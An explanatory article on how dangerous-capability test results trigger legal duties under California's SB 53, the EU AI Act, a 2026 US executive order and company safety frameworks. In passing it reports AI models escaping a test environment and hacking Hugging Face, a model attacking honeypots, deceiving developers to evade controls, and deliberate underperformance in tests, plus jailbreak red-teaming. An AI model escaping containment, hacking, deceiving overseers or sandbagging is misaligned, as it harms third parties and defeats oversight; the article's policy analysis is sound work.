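# Dangerous-capability evaluation results as regulatory triggers

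## How a test result can trigger a legal duty

Some AI laws and government schemes attach consequences to the capabilities a model shows in testing. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or can break into well-defended computer systems by itself, its developer may have to add safeguards, inform an authority or withhold the model. The test result is then a trigger, meaning a fact that brings a legal duty or power into effect. AI companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023. California gave such rules legal force in a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Union and the US federal government have each used the idea in their own way.

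In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after getting more results, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

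OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy written well beforehand, requires safeguards for a model rated Critical during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

So far, the company is only following its own rules, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adds a legal obligation. Its central provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and the mitigations that follow from its assessments. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's attorney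 general. Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions the statute. But once a company has published a promise to respond to a Critical finding with safeguards, such a finding triggers a legal duty under SB 53 to provide them.

### The terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment gives little to a reader who has no centrifuges, but might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry a good deal. Danger in this sense depends on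 who is using the model, so company thresholds usually name a kind of user, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree.

A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that measures what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI tested Astra for both. One test of tendency used "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra attacked them in none. Astra was the stronger attacker but behaved better on this test. That result did not affect the Critical designation, because the definition of Critical refers only to ability.

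A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. Developers mostly state thresholds in words, so a test score may not show whether a model has crossed one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to develop attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that material from the test may have been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts then directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it combined previously unknown flaws into working attacks on both. The expert work comes closest to the wording of the threshold, but OpenAI's own people still had to decide whether success against a browser and an operating system amounts to success against "many" critical systems.

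### Origins

The proposal to govern AI by such tests predates the statutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. The first company policy built on capability thresholds appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, nine of them with capability thresholds. These promises and policies were voluntary. SB 53 followed in September 2025, and its legislative findings describe published frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers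 did not carry out well enough.

### Four ways of testing

Question sets are the simplest form of evaluation. Biologists write questions about the steps that matter for making a pathogen, and evaluators compare the model's accuracy with that of human experts. By 2025, leading models had passed expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests, according to findings from the UK's AI Security Institute reported by CSIS. These scores measure knowledge and reasoning on paper, but they don't show whether anybody could act on the answers.

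Agent tasks are closer to real action. The evaluator gives the model tools, a working software environment and a goal, then checks whether it reaches the goal. ExploitBench, for example, gives little credit for a written account of a flaw, and the model has to produce an attack that runs. Because the model chooses its own approach, an agent task sometimes reveals more than its designers meant to measure. While working on OpenAI's set of 20 browser flaws, Astra found two others that nobody had reported and used them as part of an attack.

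In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make a model do what it should refuse to do. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. What red-teaming measures depends on the set-up, and on a finished product it mainly tests the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. A high refusal rate is therefore evidence about safeguards, but poor evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

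A human uplift trial compares people who attempt a task using a model with people who attempt it using ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference in their results is the uplift. In one trial that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 9, the model group's odds would be 4.7 to 9, a success rate of about 34% rather than 47%. A separate laboratory trial with 153 people found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a multi-stage task. A threshold that doesn't specify whether it means writing a protocol or carrying out laboratory work could therefore count as crossed based on one trial but not the other.

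### Other facts that can trigger a duty

Legislators can base legal duties on several facts that don't depend on how a model performs in a test, and SB 53 uses most of them at once. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only large developers must have a framework. Other duties depend on how a model is used. A developer that releases a new model must publish a report on it, and large developers that use their models internally must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

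The remaining kind of trigger is a past incident. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act defines these incidents narrowly. Most branches of the definition require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The act ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining branch covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

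An early test of this trigger came in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the episode. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the hack, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

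Capability still matters in that lawsuit because evaluation results could help prove what OpenAI knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The lawsuit concerns harm already done, whereas a capability trigger is meant to bring in precautions before any harm occurs.

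### Computation first, tests second

A rule requiring capability tests for every model would be hard to run, because a model can't be tested until it is built and careful testing takes time and skilled people. Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore proposed a two-stage design in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models are first chosen for scrutiny based on the amount of computation used to train them. Capability evaluations of those models then help determine which safeguards their developers must adopt.

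Computation and capability have different regulatory roles because they have different strengths. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, the calculation takes little effort, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. A threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes nearly everyone. In Heim and Koessler's worked example, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year. However, computation is only a crude proxy for risk and a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a particular model needs. Capability is more closely related to risk but much harder to measure. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, treating the computation threshold as an initial filter for further scrutiny.

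The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate the risks. Under an accompanying voluntary code of practice, signatories are expected to define risk tiers by capability. California uses thresholds for training compute (10^26 operations) and revenue to determine which developers are covered, and each developer sets capability thresholds in its own framework. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations and required companies to share red-teaming results with the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

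Testing can correct the filter's error when it catches a large model that proves harmless, sparing that model further safeguards. But a dangerous small model that the filter misses never reaches the testing stage, because no rule requires anyone to test it.

### Three jobs in law

A test result can determine whether a rule covers the model, trigger safeguards that the developer has promised, or give a government grounds to stop the model. The next three sections cover these effects in turn.

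A test result can determine which models a policy covers, whereas usually the covered models are chosen first and then tested. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, developers who take part would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, so the test result classifies models but does not bind anyone. The agencies finalised the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

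Astra's result activated promised safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle behind SB 53, which is that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The weak point is the wording of the promise, which the developer writes. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework attached to a High rating. Neither side disputed the rating, but OpenAI answered that the group had misread what the framework required, though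 it conceded, Fortune (2026) reported, that the wording was ambiguous.

Stopping a model is the most drastic of the three jobs. A government with this power could use a test result to forbid a release, restrict who has access or order a withdrawal. The June order expressly withholds this power. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes its statement that nothing in the testing provisions authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Federal testers who found an alarming capability would have no power under the order to delay the release. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR surveyed set conditions for halting a release, but the developer judges whether its own model has met them. If a government had the power to stop a model, a public authority would make that judgement instead.

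## Test results that decide which models a law covers

Two sets of rules now in force cover models based on their capabilities. The EU AI Act is binding, and its test is how a general-purpose model compares with the most capable ones in existence. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, uses a secret threshold for cyber capability.

### The EU's definition of high capability

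The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models "with systemic risk". A model usually belongs to this class because it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as abilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other harm, so a model that matches the best models of its time meets it even if nobody could do serious damage with that model.

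According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the act's preamble, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. This approach spares legislators from listing every dangerous ability in advance and lets the standard rise as models improve, without any amendment to the act. Once a model is in the class, its provider must address specific dangers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists them as cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

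The drawback is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. Suppose that only the leading models of 2026 can break into a hardened browser, and that a smaller company releases a model with the same ability in 2028. If browser defences have not improved, the 2028 model is as dangerous as the earlier ones were, but it may fall outside the class because the leading models have improved. The class also includes only general-purpose models, so it would exclude a specialised system for designing proteins, however harmful its designs could be.

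### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Read literally, the first route puts a model in the class if it matches the leaders on suitable benchmarks, even if its developer used little computation to train it. But the act doesn't name any benchmarks, set a score or specify how many models count as "the most advanced". Instead, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, without requiring any test. At the chip speed in Heim and Koessler's worked example, 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips would take about a year to reach that figure.

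Under Recital 111, the computation count includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the main training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work into those stages. The recital describes computation as only one approximation of capability, to be supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

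The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the capability condition, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan a training run's computation in advance, so this deadline can fall before training ends.

### How a provider can contest the presumption

A provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model should stay out of the class. It must show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risks even though it meets the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must base these arguments on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

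Test results are the obvious evidence. For example, a company that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model built mostly for translation could submit scores showing that the model is far behind the leaders in science, programming and planning. The burden of proof is on the company. If it doesn't substantiate its arguments, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. Because low scores help the company, the Commission has to judge how hard the testers tried to obtain high ones.

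The timing makes this harder because a company that notifies before training ends has no finished model to test. To submit its arguments with the notification, it has to rely on forecasts, perhaps from smaller models trained the same way.

### Designation and expert alerts

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class by its own decision. This can cover a capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations, or one whose provider failed to notify. The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. One criterion is benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. Others include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, and the types of input and output.

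Other criteria concern a model's reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model of moderate ability could therefore qualify through its impact. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

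A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again. Article 52 contains no equivalent procedure for models classified by their training computation, even though newer models may soon far surpass them.

The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, and its tasks include advising on classification (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Under the implementing rules, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

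According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The second ground involves no comparison with the leading models, so the panel could use it to send an alert about an older or smaller model that had turned out to be dangerous. An alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate, but to designate the model, the Commission would still have to find capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models.

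### The EU rules in practice

No designation or successful rebuttal appears to have become public by early December 2026. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but it does not seem to have done so. Providers may have contested the presumption privately, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish their arguments or its replies.

The Commission does not seem to have changed the criteria. The text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the figure of 10^25 and no list of benchmarks. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document had given low priority to rules on the criteria for designation. The scientific panel is new. It held its first meeting before the end of July and its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the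 European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Part of the explanation may be that the largest developers have little reason to dispute their status. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice, and that it prefers to settle questions in "technical compliance dialogues" before using its powers to test or restrict models. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the developer of a very capable model must have outside experts test it.

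The Commission is following the evidence it would need for a capability criterion. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, briefed the act's Advisory Forum on 16 November about developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But for now, the EU uses training computation to decide which models it covers. A developer that knows its training run will pass 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, regardless of test results.

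### Executive Order 14409

The American order uses a classified cyber benchmark, rather than computation, to decide which models it covers. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop the benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order assigns this determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials.

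The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The developer and the government can also jointly choose which trusted partners receive the model next, to help strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

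The designation identifies useful models as well as risky ones, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also help the hospital repair them. Another section of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

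This threshold is closer to a test of danger than the EU's definition is, because it concerns a specific ability that attackers could use. It is also narrower, since a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier order. CBS News reported that he did so because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

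### What followed the order

The agencies met their deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House has kept it from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Astra is the only model publicly known to have been submitted to the government under the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the submission in early September and called the process "productive". OpenAI's published ratings list Astra as Critical, but the public doesn't know whether the NSA director found it to be a covered frontier model. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so other models may have gone through the process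 without an announcement.

GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted rollout of the model while the agencies were still developing the framework. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, says roughly 100 organisations have early access under the process, with no published criteria for choosing them. She also cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

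The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, opposed the secrecy and wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in the dispute, along with criticism from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a suit for disclosure has to rest on some other law. As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a ruling or the framework's publication.

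### Can a developer tell in advance?

In the EU, a developer planning a large training run can tell beforehand whether the law will cover the model, because it knows roughly how many operations the run will take and the threshold is public.

A developer below 10^25 operations has a harder time telling whether its model matches the most advanced ones. It would have to choose the benchmarks itself and compare its scores with those of rival models, some of which may be unreleased. It also cannot know how far those rivals will have advanced by the time its model is ready. Such a developer will probably assume that its model is outside the class unless the Commission designates it.

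A developer cannot work out alone whether the American order covers its model, because the tests and the threshold are both secret. It can ask, and the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". But a reliable answer requires a model to test, and by then the developer has paid for most of the training. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run is complete, whether its model will face review.

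Coverage may also depend on a model's price and its developer's country. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would focus on top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. If so, a cheaper or foreign model could avoid review even if it had the same cyber capability as a covered one.

### Can a developer contest the finding?

The AI Act specifies what a company contesting the presumption has to file, when to file it and who will decide, but it does not clearly specify how far behind the leading models the company's model has to be. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts under the general rules of EU law, but judges would have to apply the same vague wording.

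Executive Order 14409 gives developers no way to appeal a designation by the NSA director. A developer who disagrees with one can ignore it, because the order gives the government no power to hold up a release. As long as participation really is voluntary, an appeal would add little.

De Mooy doubts that it is. She writes that the process has depended on government pressure, and that companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Earlier in the summer, the government had used an export-control order, which rests on separate legal powers, to shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days. A company that saw this may not regard a request from the same government as optional. Companies also have a commercial reason to take part, because they could tell customers that their models had completed a government security review.

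De Mooy therefore proposes that developers receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning behind a determination, with redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to another government authority. She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. The order sets a period of "up to 30 days", but in her account the GPT-5.6 rollout showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it runs out.

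### Secret benchmarks and public thresholds

The security argument for keeping test results secret is that the government wants to learn what a new model can do before other countries and criminals do. Semafor argues that this head start could be valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. If detailed results were published before owners had repaired their systems, attackers could learn which kinds of system a model can break into.

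Secrecy also helps keep test results reliable. Once a benchmark is public, its problems and solutions can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill, as OpenAI suspected of Astra's ExploitBench result. A developer who knew the exact pass mark could also tune a model to score just below it.

These arguments support keeping the test problems and detailed results secret, but they give much less reason to hide which kinds of capability bring a model under the law. De Mooy points out that American export controls have made this distinction for decades. The government published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computing hardware, so that companies could determine their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the categories of capability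 that trigger a review and a simple measure that developers can use to tell whether to expect one.

The comparison is imperfect because cyber capability has no comparable unit. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's performance from its design, and the length of an encryption key is a plain number, but measuring cyber capability takes an extended set of tests. The closest equivalent to key length is training computation. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would use it with a threshold of 10^26 operations. But De Mooy herself regards computation as only a screen, because better algorithms and additional training that uses little computation can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold.

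A threshold can still be defined in words. OpenAI published its definition of Critical long before it tested Astra, and the definition reveals nothing about the test problems. If the White House published a similar definition, developers could at least tell whether their models were likely to come close to the threshold. Borderline cases would remain uncertain because officials would have to judge whether the results met the definition, as OpenAI's staff did with Astra.

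## Thresholds that developers set and must then follow

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly let developers decide which test results call for extra safeguards on the models their laws cover. Developers must then follow the policies they write. A company that sets a higher threshold may therefore not yet need the stronger safeguards required of another company with an equally capable model.

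The EU sets out a detailed procedure for developers to choose thresholds and act on them, while California mainly requires them to publish what they have chosen.

### The European procedure

The European Commission released the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure for meeting the AI Act's duties to evaluate models and mitigate their risks. The Commission tells providers that signing the code will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, so a signatory could still be in breach of the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

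A signatory first writes a framework for assessing and responding to risks. Every framework must define capability tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company might define its first cyber tier as the ability to exploit known flaws in poorly protected software, and its second as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network. If its model has already reached the second tier, the company has to define a third.

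The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and include an estimate of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

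Testing starts while the model is still in development. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points the company chooses and justifies in its framework. For example, it might run them after every doubling of training computation, or before more employees get access to the model. These tests don't have to meet the code's full scientific standards, because they are meant as an early warning. If the results are worrying, the company should test more widely or start a full assessment.

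The company must always carry out a full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, runs its main evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the findings with its tiers and other criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

This comparison must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. The code gives no figures. Suppose a company's cyber tier starts at a 60% success rate on a set of attack tasks, and its model scores 50%. If experience suggests that a skilled attacker could add 8 points with better tools, and that planned updates could add another 5, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

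Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it. A model that reaches a tier can still be released if the signatory judges that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

### The Model Report

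The company has to defend its judgement in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and which foreseeable changes would undermine the argument. It must also include all the evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe how the testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities.

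For each relevant evaluation, the company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can't tell from a score alone why a model failed. In a cyber test, for instance, they could use the samples to check whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or ran into a software fault.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report, so officials may still be reading it after the public has started using the model.

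A report can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update it if, for example, new tools make the model more capable, a serious incident occurs, or better evaluation methods cast doubt on the original tests. The company must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

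### How thorough the tests must be

A company could stay below its own tiers by testing badly. To prevent this, the code's Appendix 3 requires at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios. If one scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain a model and build tools around it, a test using plain prompts is not enough. Testers must also match how customers are likely to use the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

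Under other provisions, evaluation teams need technical skill, knowledge of the risk in question, enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that might lower the scores. According to Samwald and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is a substantial delay for a company racing a competitor to release a model.

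Besides running its own tests, the company must have the model tested by qualified evaluators who have no financial or managerial ties to the company, and must give them adequate access. This requirement does not apply if the model closely resembles an earlier one, or if the company cannot find a suitable evaluator despite starting the search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that cannot find an evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

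### Lighter duties for similar models

A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would learn little from repeating every test. Appendix 2 therefore reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference from the reference model that could materially increase the risk.

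If the model qualifies, the provider does not need external evaluators for that risk. A model that qualifies on every identified risk is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The provider must still explain in the Model Report why the comparison holds. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

The reference model need not have gone through the full procedure. It can be one that was already on the market when the chapter was published, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Providers may also disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A provider could compare each slightly more capable model with the one before it, until its newest model was much more capable than its first. Under the code, these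 comparisons should have a wide safety margin, but the provider does not have to compare the newest model with the first.

### California's statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prescribes much less procedure. It requires developers only to describe their approach to thresholds and safeguards, including how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Thresholds may have several tiers, but the act does not require them to be measurable, include a safety margin or meet any standard of elicitation.

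When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The act does not separately require developers to tell the state when a model crosses a threshold, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

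Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information about a broken promise. The act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated it and report this to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation.

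Penalties depend on the severity of the violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer above the act's $500 million revenue threshold. A company found to have broken its own safety policy might lose more from bad publicity and lost customers than from the fine.

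### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Under the terms that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

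Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final act does not require them.

How much an audit can reveal depends on its scope. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, examined company promises about audits in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review roughly once a year, but only of procedural compliance. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every promised test without considering whether the company's thresholds were low enough to prevent serious harm.

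### What a threshold looks like

Developers describe similar dangers in different terms. The table summarises one biological and one cyber threshold from the policies that three companies had in force in late 2025. OpenAI's thresholds are from its "High" level, one below "Critical".

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. | None. The policy listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation. |
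| OpenAI | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift in reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. |

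Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds both specify a type of user, so evaluators know whom to recruit for an uplift trial. OpenAI's also specifies a baseline, the tools of 2021, which stops the threshold from rising as newer AI models become ordinary tools. But neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is defined numerically. If a trial found that a model doubled novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, the company would still have to decide whether that increase met the threshold.

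Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, which no capability test measures directly. To apply them, the company must combine test results with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. This brings the thresholds closer to what legislators care about but makes the result harder for an outsider to check.

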